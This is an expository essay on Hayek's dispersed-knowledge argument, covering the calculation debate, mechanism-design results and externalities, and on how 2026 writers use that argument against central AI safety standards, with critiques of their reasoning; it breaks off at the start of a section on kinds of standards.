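# Hayek's dispersed-knowledge argument and central safety standards for AI

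## Hayek's argument about knowledge and prices

The dispersed-knowledge argument in economics concerns who should make decisions. Its best-known version comes from a 1945 essay by the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992). Knowledge is dispersed when many people each hold part of what bears on a decision and no one holds all of it. Hayek argued that much of the knowledge people need to use resources well is dispersed and that no central authority can collect it, but that market prices let people act on it anyway. He was arguing against the central planning of whole economies. Writers on AI policy now use the argument against central safety standards for AI, meaning binding safety requirements that one authority sets for every firm in a given class. Hayek was writing about tin, freight and idle machines, and he accepted some safety rules, so whether the argument applies to AI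 depends on what exactly it assumes.

### The socialist calculation debate

Hayek's essay came late in a debate that Ludwig von Mises, another Austrian economist, had started in 1920. Mises asked how a socialist state would decide what to make and which resources to use. Suppose it needs a railway to the far side of a mountain range. A tunnel takes more steel and explosives, while a route around the mountains takes more land and track. Planners need prices to work out which is cheaper, because tonnes of steel and hectares of land can't be added together. But where the state owns all the steel and land, nobody trades them, so they have no prices. According to the summary that opens the Mises Institute's *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises concluded that planners in this position have no method of finding the most effective combination of resources.

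One mathematical reply drew on Enrico Barone and Fred Taylor, who had treated an economy as a system of equations with prices as the unknowns. A planner who solved the equations would have the missing prices. According to the HET Website's *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, Hayek objected in 1935 that the equations required more information than anyone could easily get, and that there would be thousands of them to solve.

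Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, then found a way to do without the equations. In his "market socialism", a central planning board sets prices and corrects them by trial and error. *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, by Boettke, Candela and Truitt, quotes the economist Robert Heilbroner's description of the procedure, in which the board watches its warehouse stocks, lowers a price when goods pile up and raises it when they run out. According to Maskin (2015), in *Friedrich von Hayek and mechanism design*, Lange and Abba Lerner both claimed that planners could in principle reproduce the workings of a market and even improve on it by correcting its failures.

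Heilbroner, who was a student in the 1930s, remembered a general feeling that Lange had won. In 1990, as the Soviet system was collapsing, he wrote that Mises had been right after all. Boettke and colleagues, who side with Mises, report that the economist Duncan Foley reopened the debate in 2020, arguing in part that electronic computers can handle calculations of the size Mises thought impossible.

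A faster computer resolves the objection that central planning requires solving thousands of equations, but it doesn't settle where the numbers in those equations come from. Hayek's 1945 essay is about that second problem.

### The argument of 1945

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) granted that if someone knew all the available resources and everyone's preferences, finding the best use of the resources would be a problem of pure logic, which economists had already solved. In the solution, any two goods trade off against each other at the same rate in every use. Suppose a cannery could swap a kilogram of tin for 20 kilograms of coal and do just as well, while a solder works would give up 30 kilograms of coal for the same tin. The tin would be better used at the solder works, and trading it for 25 kilograms of coal would leave both firms better off. Hayek denied that anyone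 ever has all this information. Each person knows only part of it, and what different people know is incomplete and often contradictory. An economist who starts from "given" data therefore leaves out the harder problem of how to make use of this scattered knowledge.

For Hayek, everybody who allocates resources plans, and the dispute is over whether one authority plans for the whole system or many people plan separately. He called the second arrangement competition. He saw planning by organised industries as an intermediate case that amounted to monopoly. His test was which arrangement makes fuller use of existing knowledge, either by bringing scattered knowledge to a central authority or by giving individuals the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans in with everyone else's. The argument is therefore comparative. Making it requires showing both that other people know more than the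 authority and that they learn enough about the rest of the world to use their knowledge well.

The answer depends on the kind of knowledge. Scientific knowledge, in Hayek's sense, is knowledge of general rules. For example, tin melts at about 232 degrees Celsius in every workshop, so one metallurgist can establish this for all of them. Hayek granted that for such knowledge "a body of suitably chosen experts may be in the best position", although somebody still has to choose the experts.

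Knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place includes knowing that a machine stands idle, that a worker has an unused skill, or that a warehouse holds surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. Hayek's examples of people who make a living from such knowledge are the shipper who fills the empty or half-empty holds of tramp steamers, the estate agent, and the arbitrageur who profits from differences between local prices. Almost everyone has some knowledge of this sort that nobody else has, and others can benefit from it only if that person makes the decisions that depend on it or actively helps to make them.

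Hayek thought that expert knowledge was only a small part of what it takes to run an economy. His reasons were about economies, and he did not say that the same is true of every problem. General rules mostly determine how much weight a steel bridge can bear, while deciding which lorry should cross it this afternoon depends mostly on knowing who is waiting for what. Anyone who objects to a central rule in Hayek's name therefore first has to establish, on grounds outside his essay, which kind of knowledge that rule needs.

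Later writers often bring in tacit knowledge here, meaning know-how that its holder can use but cannot fully put into words, such as a welder's feel for a good joint. Hayek does not use the term in the essay. He comes near it when he notes that two managers with the same equipment can end up with very different costs, and that people constantly rely on rules and symbols they do not understand. But most of his examples do not involve tacit knowledge. The shipper could describe a half-empty steamer in one short telegram. The difficulty is that this fact is one of millions, matters for only a few days, and matters to people the shipper has never met. The distinction has practical consequences because an authority can ask people for facts they are able to state, but asking does not help much with tacit knowledge.

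Hayek argued that collecting these facts as statistics would not work, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and a decision may depend on those differences. In a national figure for tin stocks, a tonne in a port warehouse counts the same as a tonne in a remote depot. Lange's planning board would have the same problem, since a board that watches inventories sees only the categories in which it keeps them. Hayek went as far as to write that such knowledge by its nature cannot enter into statistics. His argument is persuasive for statistics but less so for other ways of passing information upwards, such as a conversation, an inspection or a detailed written report, which the essay hardly considers.

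This problem is pressing because circumstances change. If a planner could draw up a detailed plan for years ahead and everyone could stick to it, the planner would have to gather the facts only once. Hayek maintained that economic problems arise always and only because something has changed. He thought planners underrate change because they look at totals, which stay steady only because people further down keep making adjustments. For example, when one supplier fails to deliver, another steps in at once. He therefore concluded that the ultimate decisions must go to the people who are familiar with the circumstances, the "man on the spot".

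Decentralisation makes use of what the man on the spot knows, but it also leaves decisions to someone who knows very little beyond his own workshop. Almost anything that happens in the world might affect what he ought to do. In Hayek's argument, prices let him take account of these wider events.

### The tin example

Hayek gave the example of tin becoming scarcer because, somewhere in the world, either a new use for it has turned up or a source has disappeared. He thought it very significant that it makes no difference which of these has happened. The few people who know of the event directly bid for tin or divert it, and the price rises. Other users learn from the price that some of the tin they used to consume now earns more elsewhere, and they economise. Some switch to substitutes, which makes those scarcer, so the people who already used them look for substitutes too. The effect spreads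 to the things people make from tin and to whatever can replace them. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, though hardly any of them know what made it scarcer.

In an invented example, tin costs 20 dollars a kilogram and three firms buy it. A solder works would pay up to 40, because it has no substitute. A cannery would pay up to 23, because above that price it would be cheaper to switch to glass jars. A pewter workshop would pay up to 21, because its customers wouldn't accept higher prices. Then a mine floods, and the price of tin rises to 25. The workshop stops buying tin, the cannery switches to glass, and the solder works keeps buying. The remaining tin goes to the firm that can least do without it, though none of the firms needs to know about the flood or the other firms. To get the same result, a planner would need all three firms' limits, which the firms may not have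 worked out until the price changed.

A price signal is a price change that leads people to adjust without knowing its cause. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network, and its users to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. He was impressed by "how little the individual participants need to know" to act correctly. He claimed that people move in the right direction, but acknowledged that their adjustments are probably never perfect and that prices guide them less well the more rigid those prices become.

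The tin example also depends on several conditions that Hayek had no need to dwell on. People own tin and trade it, so it has a price. A buyer who economises keeps the saving, and a trader who hears of the shortage early makes money by acting on it. The firm that buys a kilogram of tin bears the cost of using it. If any of these conditions is missing, there may be no price, or the price may be wrong.

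### What economists later proved

Hayek disliked much of the mathematics of his day and offered no proof. The proofs came from mechanism design, the study of which institutions can bring about a desired outcome, which grew out of the calculation debate. According to Maskin, the debate directly inspired the field's founder, Leonid Hurwicz. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) explains that Hurwicz in 1960 defined a mechanism as a system of communication in which participants send messages to one another or to a message centre, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. Because a market and a planning board that asks everyone for a full report both fit this definition, economists can compare how much communication each requires.

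Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter made that comparison in 1974, building on Hurwicz's work. The setting is an exchange economy, in which *n* traders own fixed stocks of *m* goods and swap them, and nobody produces anything. The aim is an efficient outcome, meaning that no trader could do better without another doing worse. According to Hammond (2004), in *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures*, a competitive market needs a message of *n*(*m* − 1) numbers to reach such an outcome.

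The count is easy to check. Only relative prices matter, so one good can serve as the yardstick, and that leaves *m* − 1 prices. A trader's purchases and sales would take *m* numbers to list, but what the trader buys must be worth what the trader sells, so the last number follows from the others, which leaves *m* − 1. The last trader's dealings follow from everyone else's, because whatever the others buy on balance, that trader must have sold. So there are *n* − 1 traders with *m* − 1 free numbers each. Altogether:

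(*m* − 1) + (*n* − 1)(*m* − 1) = *n*(*m* − 1)

With two traders and two goods, this comes to two numbers, one price and one quantity. If the price is two sacks of wheat for a bar of tin and Anna sells three bars, her partner must give her six sacks. With 1,000 traders and 50 goods, it comes to 49,000 numbers, of which 49 are prices and 48,951 are quantities. By comparison, if all 1,000 people had to report how they rank every possible combination of the 50 goods, in general no finite list of numbers would be enough.

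Mount, Reiter and Hurwicz proved that no mechanism in a broad class reaches efficient outcomes with fewer numbers than the market. In 1982 James Jordan showed, under further technical assumptions, that only mechanisms equivalent to the market need so few. Maskin restates the result in terms of the individual trader, which is closer to Hayek's wording. In his version, a trader has to report *m* − 1 numbers and know *m* − 1 numbers, and no efficient mechanism can require fewer.

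The class is broad, but it requires that each trader be able to respond from knowledge of their own stocks and tastes alone, and that nobody end up worse off than before trading. It also includes a continuity condition, which prevents anyone from encoding several numbers in the digits of one. The theorem concerns checking an answer. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, describe the process as if an all-knowing auctioneer announced the final prices and trades and each trader accepted or refused. So *n*(*m* − 1) does not measure how many rounds of haggling real traders would need to arrive at those prices. Walker, in *On the informational size of message spaces*, showed that the theorem is true under some reasonable definitions of "informationally efficient", including the one he found most appealing, and false under others.

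How many numbers a mechanism needs depends on what it has to achieve, though the difference is sometimes very small. The basic theorem assumes that traders follow the rules. If doing so must also be in each trader's own interest, given what the others are doing, Reiter and Reichelstein (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, put the requirement at roughly *n*(*m* − 1) + *m*/(*n* − 1). For 1,000 traders and 50 goods, this adds about a twentieth of one number. Requiring fairness adds more. Kirman and Calsamiglia (1993), in *A Unique Informationally Efficient and Decentralized Mechanism with Fair Outcomes*, found that a mechanism whose outcomes are both fair and efficient needs at least *n* × *m* numbers, or 50,000 in the same example.

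Goods that come in whole units weaken the argument much more. The original theorem assumes that people can divide goods as finely as they like and that they prefer mixtures to extremes. Nisan and Segal studied auctions of indivisible items, such as radio licences, where the value of one item to a bidder may depend on which others the bidder wins. Any procedure guaranteed to find the best allocation in such an auction must in effect discover a price for every possible bundle, which means more than a billion prices for 30 items. Prices are still necessary here, which supports Hayek, but they no longer save effort.

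The condition that matters most for safety is the absence of externalities. An externality is a harm or benefit to other people for which the person causing it neither pays nor is paid. In the tin story, suppose the smelter's smoke makes the neighbours ill. The price of 25 dollars reflects the flooded mine, the cannery's option of using jars and the pewter customers' willingness to wait, but not the neighbours' illness, because nobody in the market for tin has to pay for it. Buyers will respond to the price as Hayek described, and they will use too much tin. Maskin therefore judges Hayek's claim about information to be correct in settings without significant externalities. He adds that Hayek acknowledged this limit, accepting that a market cannot supply goods whose benefits nobody can restrict to those willing to pay.

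Economists have extended the theorem to some economies with externalities, but the mechanism that needs the least information there is no longer the ordinary market. *A Unique Informationally Efficient Allocation Mechanism In Economies With Consumption Externalities* (Tian, 2004) found that, for externalities in consumption, it is a version of the Lindahl scheme, in which each person faces an individual price for the effects that concern them. Prices can therefore still handle these effects in theory, but someone would first have to create the prices. Hammond points out that this means deciding who holds which rights, such as whether polluters may emit what they like or must pay for all the damage they do.

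In other procedures, a central body asks people for what they know. Suppose a filter that would clean the smelter's smoke for three households costs 100 dollars. Each household has a reason to understate what clean air is worth to it and let the others pay. In the early 1970s Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a way around this, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes. Each household reports a value, and the centre buys the filter if the reports add up to more than the cost. Each household then pays the cost minus what the *other* households reported. If the reports are 50, 40 and 30, they total 120, so the centre buys the filter and the households pay 30, 20 and 10. A household's report affects whether there is a filter but never how much that household pays for it, so it always does best to report honestly. The procedure's weakness is that the payments total only 60 dollars,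 which doesn't cover the cost of the filter. Still, the example shows that a central body can obtain dispersed knowledge that no market price would have revealed, by asking for it in the right form.

### Who is who in AI safety

The parties to the debate over AI standards are easy to confuse, partly because one company may play several roles. The *developer* is the organisation that trains an AI model and releases it or offers access to it. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the model to work in a particular setting, such as a hospital that has it draft discharge letters or a bank that has it screen loan applications. The *user* is the person at the keyboard, such as the doctor who reads and signs the draft. The *regulator* is the public authority that sets and enforces requirements for any of these. Often the developer keeps the model on its own computers and deployers reach it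 over the internet, so the developer can watch for misuse, change the model or cut a customer off. An *open-weight* model has weights that its developer has published. Weights are the very large set of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model, run it privately and retrain it for new purposes, and the developer cannot see what they do with it or take it back.

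## The argument as it is made against AI safety standards

In 2026 several American writers used Hayek's argument against proposals to regulate AI. They agree that officials know too little to regulate it well, but differ over which proposals they oppose and over what is supposed to coordinate decisions about AI, as the price of tin coordinates the decisions of solder works and canneries.

### Who makes the argument

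Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, makes the broadest version of the argument in *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*, published in the magazine City Journal in September 2026. Shortly before, some employees of AI laboratories had publicly resigned, more than 1,300 had signed a letter calling for slower development, and several leading politicians had joined calls for a pause or for new government powers. Thierer objects to moratoria, switches that would let a government take control of an AI system, licensing modeled on drug approval, public ownership of leading developers, and the patchwork of more than 1,800 state AI bills. He attributes all of these measures to fears about *alignment*, the process of trying to make AI systems behave in line with human goals and values. He thinks alignment can become a pretext for political control, because somebody has to decide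 whose values count. He borrows the phrase "pretence of knowledge" from Hayek's 1974 Nobel lecture to describe the belief that experts understand society well enough to direct everyone else's choices.

Some of these proposals come much closer than others to the planning that Hayek attacked. A government that owned the leading developers would have to decide what they build and for whom, which is central planning in Hayek's sense. A licensing authority would decide only whether a particular model is safe enough to release. A developer that trains its model to refuse requests for malware is only making a decision about its own product, as any manufacturer does. The letter from laboratory staff is also a problem for Thierer's argument, because many of Hayek's men on the spot, the people who know what the newest models can do, work in the laboratories. They may be wrong, and their employers may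 gain from rules that hold back rivals, but Hayek's appeal to the man on the spot is not a reason to dismiss them.

*Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, a July 2026 paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, responds to an executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to develop voluntary frameworks, reporting standards and oversight mechanisms for advanced models. Most of the argument over the order concerned whether Washington or the states should regulate AI. The center argues that neither can do it effectively, because neither has the knowledge to determine what AI should become, and even if they had it, politics would turn limited oversight into extensive control. The point about politics comes from the Virginia school of economics, which studies voters and officials as people with their own interests, and it would hold even if regulators knew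 everything. The point about knowledge is Hayek's, but it applies to determining what a technology should become, which few safety standards involve. For example, a regulator can require emergency brakes in lifts without deciding how lifts should develop.

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues against a narrower target and in much more detail in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He opposes laws written for one technology, such as state statutes on deepfakes, algorithmic decisions, and "dark patterns" (interface designs that pressure or mislead users). He would leave AI to the law that already applies to everybody, including contract, fraud, negligence and consumer protection law. He accepts that new legislation is sometimes sensible but thinks it should be rare, modest and general.

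Dickinson's main example is the self-driving car. To write the best possible rules for it, legislators would first need scientific information about what cameras, radar and laser sensors can do, and about the software that makes decisions in real time. Even if they got that information, which is hard to get, they would still need to know how people in different communities treat traffic norms, how much risk each person will accept, how each weighs convenience against safety, and what the local roads and weather are like. Dickinson holds that this second kind of knowledge is out of reach even in principle, because much of it is tacit and people often don't have it themselves until they have to choose. He gives the example of insuring a house he had recently bought, where neither he nor anyone else knew how much fire cover suited him until he chose it.

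The insurance example works because the buyer pays the premium and suffers most of the loss if he has bought too little. A passenger in a hurry might accept a more aggressive self-driving car, but part of the risk falls on the cyclist in the next lane. Letting each passenger choose the level of risk would ignore the cyclist's tolerance for it. Dickinson also expects his legislators to maximise everyone's welfare, which is unusually hard. Requiring a car to detect a pedestrian at night and stop in time is much less ambitious, and depends mostly on knowledge of sensors and brakes.

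Dickinson also draws a warning from medicine, where recent reviews still disagree about moderate drinking after at least a century of interest in the question. One found that a single drink a day raises the risk of liver cirrhosis and several cancers, while another found more breast cancer but lower mortality overall. He asks what hope there is of legislating wisely about generative AI if experts can't settle that. This is a good reason for caution, but it isn't an example of dispersed knowledge, because nobody has the answer and drinkers don't each hold a piece of it. The same is true when he asks whether a law against deceptive political deepfakes does more good than the parody it deters would have done, and answers that no one knows.

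His defenders could reply that free experiment will produce the missing knowledge, and Hayek did later describe competition as a discovery procedure. But the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule, in *The Invisible Hand in Legal and Political Theory* (2010), regards the claim that such a process makes discoveries as empirical but impossible to verify in practice. Also, a failed experiment with a self-driving car may kill a stranger, whereas one in the tin trade mainly hurts the firm that tried it.

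Despite these doubts, the argument has reached people who worry about AI safety. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, read Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies*, a 1998 defence of open-ended change, on Thierer's recommendation. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) wrote that the book's contrast between dynamism and stasis captured what was wrong with some AI safety proposals better than the usual criticisms did.

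### What takes the place of prices

The writers on AI keep Hayek's scattered knowledge, but they put other things where he put prices.

In Dickinson's version, courts apply general law to one case after another. Suppose a website shows a countdown timer with ten minutes left on a sale that has no time limit. Nobody needs a statute on countdown timers, because the law of fraud already forbids lying to get someone's money, whether in speech, in writing or through the design of a web page. The parties bring the facts, a judge decides, and other judges follow the decision where the facts are similar. The law thus comes to reflect knowledge of particular circumstances that no legislature had in advance.

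But liability works very differently from a price. The price of tin rose soon after the mine flooded, but a court case starts only after the harm and may take years. The cannery didn't need to know the cause, whereas a judge has to establish it. Everyone else then has to learn of the ruling and work out whether it applies to them. Courts also hear only about harms that somebody notices, traces to a defendant and can afford to sue over. The prospect of paying damages affects a firm somewhat as a price would, but only to the extent that such suits succeed.

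A court is also an authority that relies on what people tell it. If judges can learn enough from witnesses and documents to decide whether a hospital acted carefully, then a public official can acquire knowledge of particular circumstances. Dickinson can still say that a judge deals with one case in hindsight, while a legislator must deal with thousands in advance. That difference is serious, but it is one of degree, and Dickinson had claimed that officials could not acquire such knowledge at all.

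Dickinson's alternative is also partly centralised. One of the general laws he considers adequate for dark patterns is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices. Congress wrote it, a federal agency enforces it, and it binds sellers across the country. Dickinson is therefore distinguishing general rules from specific ones, whereas Hayek in 1945 was distinguishing one planner from many. A rule can be both central and general, so someone who accepts section 5 does not object to central rules as such.

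Thierer relies on *spontaneous order*, Hayek's term for patterns that arise from people adjusting to one another without anybody designing them. Languages, customs and markets are common examples. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* uses the same idea against the European Union's AI Act and proposals to license large models, and cites Hayek as the authority on what regulates innovation when government does not.

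Spontaneous order is a much wider category than the price system, and economists have proved much less about it. The theorems of Hurwicz, Mount and Reiter concern people who trade at prices in an economy without externalities. They don't show that reputation, professional custom or imitation among software firms will make good use of scattered knowledge. Each of those might, but someone would have to show how. A hospital that hears of another's bad experience with a model may drop it, which is a kind of signal. But the hospital that had the bad experience has reasons to keep quiet, while a trader who hears of a tin shortage makes money by acting on the news, and so reveals it.

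Even people sympathetic to Hayek disagree about how much guidance the idea gives. Timothy Sandefur, in *The Light "Between the Lines" Is Doing All the Work* (2009), agreed that Hayek's critique had dealt with many of the fallacies behind economic planning and that order can emerge from unplanned processes. But he thought the idea was practically useless for advising a politician or a voter, and liable to become an excuse for indifference to injustice. Bruce Caldwell, in *Making Sense of Hayek on Spontaneous Order* (2009), describes another of Sandefur's objections, that every spontaneous order contains designed parts, so whether an order counts as spontaneous depends on the observer's point of view. In the AI industry, for example, a developer's usage policy that binds thousands of deployers looks like a central rule to a deployer and like one firm's offer among several to an economist.

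Wood, Murtazashvili and Madison (2025) warn that some emergent orders, which nobody planned, are harmful, and that generative AI can contribute to them by spreading persuasive content further. Their paper, *An emergent order perspective on governance of generative AI*, appeared in the Review of Austrian Economics, a journal in Hayek's own tradition. They would rely on private governance and on soft law, meaning codes and guidance without legal force, within a federal structure. They share the suspicion of heavy central regulation but do not assume that what emerges is likely to be safe.

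### The argument in four premises

Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, takes it as obvious that AI is risky and asks where the risk attaches, and whether a proposed fix targets that point. Hayek's argument calls for the same treatment, because it may succeed against a rule on hospital software and fail against a rule on what a model may help people to build. Its strongest version has four premises:

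1. Using an AI system safely depends on deployment-specific knowledge, which is knowledge of the setting, users, safeguards and stakes of one particular use.
2. A regulator cannot obtain this knowledge in usable form, or cannot obtain it in time.
3. Some decentralised process puts the knowledge to use.
4. That process counts the harm that a use of AI does to other people.

If all four claims are true, a central safety standard will tend to do worse than the decentralised process. Dickinson offers some support for each, since he thinks courts use local facts and negligence law holds people responsible for harm. The argument is comparative, so the regulator's ignorance alone would not be enough to establish its conclusion. Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, disputes even that the regulator is ignorant.

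An invented example shows why it matters whether harm to others is counted. Doctors at two hospitals use the same model to draft discharge letters. A pharmacist already reads every letter at the first hospital, but the second has no pharmacist at weekends. An extra check on doses would cost each hospital 10,000 dollars a year. It would prevent 4,000 dollars' worth of harm to patients at the first hospital and 30,000 dollars' worth at the second. A regulator who knows only the average, 17,000 dollars, requires the check at both. The rule costs 20,000 dollars and prevents 34,000 dollars' worth of harm, for a net gain of 14,000 dollars.

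If each hospital decides for itself and must pay for all the harm it causes, only the one without weekend cover buys the check, and the gain is 20,000 dollars. The extra 6,000 dollars is the value of local knowledge in this example, which is Hayek's point. If the hospitals instead pay for only a fifth of the harm, the check would save the one without weekend cover 6,000 dollars but cost it 10,000, so it doesn't buy it. Neither hospital then buys the check, and the gain is zero, although both know their own wards as well as before.

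The premise about deployment-specific knowledge fails in other cases. If a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen, it can do so anywhere, and testers can discover this in a laboratory without knowing anything about the beginner. Only the user's intention remains local, and in this case the man on the spot is the person who may intend harm. Hayek could assume that a shipper who knew of an empty hold would use that knowledge to carry cargo. But some people who privately know how they will use an AI system plan to do harm with it, and leaving the decision to them lets them use their knowledge for that purpose.

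The four premises are also a stronger objection to some central standards than to others. A rule that replaces local judgement discards local knowledge. A minimum requirement does so only for the people it constrains, and it leaves everyone free to do more. In the example, a hospital that knows its weekend staff are inexperienced can add a further check whatever the regulator requires. The rule wastes money only where the minimum is too high for the setting, as at the hospital with the pharmacist.

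### What Hayek wrote about safety rules

Hayek had stated his own view of safety rules a year before the 1945 essay, in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), which distinguishes controls on prices or quantities from controls on methods of production. He thought that controls on prices or quantities stop competition from coordinating people's plans, because prices then no longer reflect changes in circumstances. In the tin example, suppose the government caps the price at 20 dollars after the mine floods. The pewter workshop, the cannery and the solder works all still want to buy, but there isn't enough tin for all three, and the workshop can't learn from the price that the others need it more.

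A control on methods does not have this effect. If the government requires every smelter to fit a filter, tin costs more to make and its price rises. Buyers who can do without it leave the market, as they did after the flood, without needing to know about filters. The price still guides buyers, and it now includes the cost of the precaution. Hayek therefore accepted such rules, provided that they affect all potential producers equally and that nobody uses them to control prices and quantities indirectly. His examples are bans on certain poisonous substances, special precautions in their use, limits on working hours, and sanitary requirements. He called these "fully compatible with the preservation of competition" and said that the only remaining question was whether the advantages of a particular rule exceeded its social costs.

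Many proposed AI standards are rules of this type. Requirements that every developer test its models for dangerous abilities before release, or that a deployer keep a human in charge of certain decisions, are special precautions. A rule that binds only the largest developers can still pass the test of equal treatment, just as a rule about arsenic can bind only those who handle arsenic, provided the threshold tracks the danger and not mainly the firms' lobbying power. Licensing is more doubtful on Hayek's terms, because he insisted that entry to a trade be open to all on equal terms, and existing firms can use a licence to keep others out. Dickinson fears this outcome, arguing that dominant firms supply regulators with the expertise they lack and present their own practices as the standard. A pause on training new models is closer still to the controls on quantity that Hayek rejected.

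In the same chapter, Hayek himself held that competition and private property are useful only if owners benefit from all the useful services their property renders and suffer for all the damage its use does to others. Where it is impracticable to charge owners for that damage, he accepted that the price system becomes ineffective and direct regulation by authority has to take the place of prices. His examples were the harmful effects of deforestation, some methods of farming, and the smoke and noise of factories. He added that the need for regulation in such cases is no reason to suppress competition where it can work.

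The chapter still gives opponents of AI standards some support. Whether a precaution is worth its cost is a question of fact, and if the costs and benefits vary from one deployment to the next, the official who must answer it faces the knowledge problem again. Hayek did not say how the official should find out. But he evidently didn't think the difficulty was fatal, since he described such rules as possibly well worth while.

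Makovi (2016), in *The Freedom of the Prices*, reads Hayek more strictly. Scholars disagree about whether *The Road to Serfdom* was aimed only at full central planning or also at today's regulated economies. Makovi accepts that full planning was the specific target but argues that the reasoning reaches further. He calls command-and-control regulation, in which the state tells firms what to do, a "light" form of command socialism. Every such rule makes a decision that people would otherwise have made with their own knowledge, and for Makovi this links Hayek's ideal of the rule of law to his theory of prices. The argument has force against an official who decides case by case which firms may release a model, since a firm can't plan around a decision it can't predict. It has much less force against a fixed precaution that applies to everyone, and Hayek's own list of permitted rules includes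 rules on poisons, however strictly his general principles are read.

Some of Hayek's admirers object to the passages in which he accepts limits on working hours and subsidies for things that benefit others. In *Hayek's Road to Serfdom* (1996), the libertarian economist Walter Block concluded from them that Hayek was at best a lukewarm supporter of free markets. Block argues that adults have a right to agree to whatever working week they like. He adds that hours fell because workers became more productive, and that a legal limit of 40 hours in a much poorer century would have starved people. He calls the case for such subsidies a Pandora's box, because window boxes, soap and smiles also benefit others, and a government that may act on that ground may do almost anything.

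Block denies that smoke pollution is a market failure. He blames the government for not enforcing property rights. The law prevents a person from dumping rubbish on a neighbour's lawn, but it may allow him to burn the rubbish first and let it land there as soot, as it did for many years.

Hayek wanted a substitute for prices only where the gap between private and social costs becomes important, which rules out window boxes and smiles. The argument about soot is better, but it assumes that the neighbour knows whose soot it is. In a town with a thousand chimneys, no one can say which one made a particular child ill, so the right to sue is of little use. Both situations arise with AI. A patient who receives the wrong dose knows which hospital to blame, but someone who loses savings to a cloned voice may never learn who made the call, let alone which open-weight model the caller used. Hayek's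 practical condition was that the damage can be "effectively charged" to the owner, and a right that victims cannot use does not meet it.

Block reports in his complaint that Hayek again said, in a radio discussion in April 1945, that he had no objection to government stepping in where competition cannot possibly do the job. This was a few months before the essay on knowledge appeared. Hayek's passages on safety were therefore deliberate, and the case for ruling out AI safety standards on principle has support in Block's work but not in Hayek's.

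### Many minds and one planner

In *The Hayek Fallacy* (2008), Adrian Vermeule raises a more basic objection, which would apply even if every AI harm had a price. He points out that Hayek's 1945 essay compares what many people know with what a "single mind" could know, and that Hayek names nobody who wanted a single mind to run the economy. A modern legislature has hundreds of members and thousands of staff, hears from citizens and interest groups, and delegates to agencies that consult panels of experts. The fallacy is to compare a market of many minds with one imaginary planner. Vermeule claims only that this comparison cannot show whether markets or governments use knowledge better.

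He supports the point with the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If voters judge independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, the majority in a group of three is right about 65 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. Politics too can therefore combine scattered judgements into a judgement more accurate than any single voter's.

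Vermeule extends the charge to people who prefer judges to legislators. They credit courts with the accumulated wisdom of generations and compare this with "the lawmaker", as though a legislature were one person. The charge applies partly to Dickinson. He discusses real legislatures, with their lobbyists and their shortage of technical staff, but he compares courts over centuries with legislators at the moment of acting. Precedents may also hold less wisdom than their number suggests. *Vermeule's Hayek*, a blog reply, quotes a later post in which Vermeule observes that judges can follow earlier judges in the hope that they thought the matter through, and that those earlier judges may have done the same. A long line of cases could then contain less information than one careful ruling.

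In a comment on the original post, Steve Horwitz, an economist in Hayek's tradition, agreed that "one mind" was a misleading phrase but said that Hayek had meant to ask Vermeule's own question, which is how well different institutions use what people know. He thought the experts Vermeule mentions don't help, because they bring expert knowledge, while Hayek was concerned with tacit knowledge and knowledge of time and place. Vermeule (2015), in *Local and Global Knowledge in the Administrative State*, maintains that institutions other than markets can gather local and tacit knowledge too. However, his case for central coordination rests on the White House office that reviews federal rules, and he says himself that this office brings together information scattered around the bureaucracy, not around society, so the departments still would not learn from it whether a hospital has a pharmacist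 at weekends.

The other reader, David Bloch, made the better reply. However many people contribute to a statute, the legislature issues one rule and closes off the alternatives, whereas a court's decision covers only its own facts. This moves the problem from the knowledge that goes into a rule to the uniformity of the rule itself. The jury theorem is about many people answering one question that has one right answer, but the two hospitals face different questions about different wards. If a thousand hospitals voted on whether to require the extra check, the one with the pharmacist and the one without would still receive the same instruction. Hayek's argument therefore applies not only to a single mind but to any body, however large and well informed, that issues one instruction for many different circumstances.

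How much local knowledge a central standard wastes depends on what it requires. A standard that requires hospitals to install a particular piece of checking software makes almost no use of what each hospital knows about its own wards. Far less of that knowledge is wasted if the standard instead requires hospitals to keep dosing errors below a stated rate, because each hospital can use what it knows to decide how.

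## What different AI safety standards require a regulator to know

How badly Hayek's problem affects an AI safety standard depends on what a regulator has to know to write it and to check that firms comply.

### Three meanings of "centralised"

Critics who call AI regulation centralised may mean that one authority makes the rule, that the rule is the same for everyone, or that firms must follow it. Any of these can occur without the others. An official who decides each model's licence on its merits is a single authority without a uniform rule. Paper sizes are uniform across most of the world, though in most places no law requires shops to sell A4. Courts compel clinics to pay damages, but there are many courts, and each judgment concerns one set of facts.

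A central safety standard has three features, and each causes a different difficulty. A single authority sets it, and that authority has to collect what it needs to know. It is uniform, which leaves local knowledge unused even if the authority has all of it. It is compulsory, which stops a person who knows that the rule is wrong for his case from ignoring it. Lawmakers can soften each feature separately, for example by allowing waivers or by setting different requirements for different classes of firm.

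### Design, performance and management-based standards

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a developer's general-purpose model to build a website chatbot that answers customers' medical questions. One obvious danger is that a customer describes symptoms of a heart attack and the chatbot suggests an antacid.

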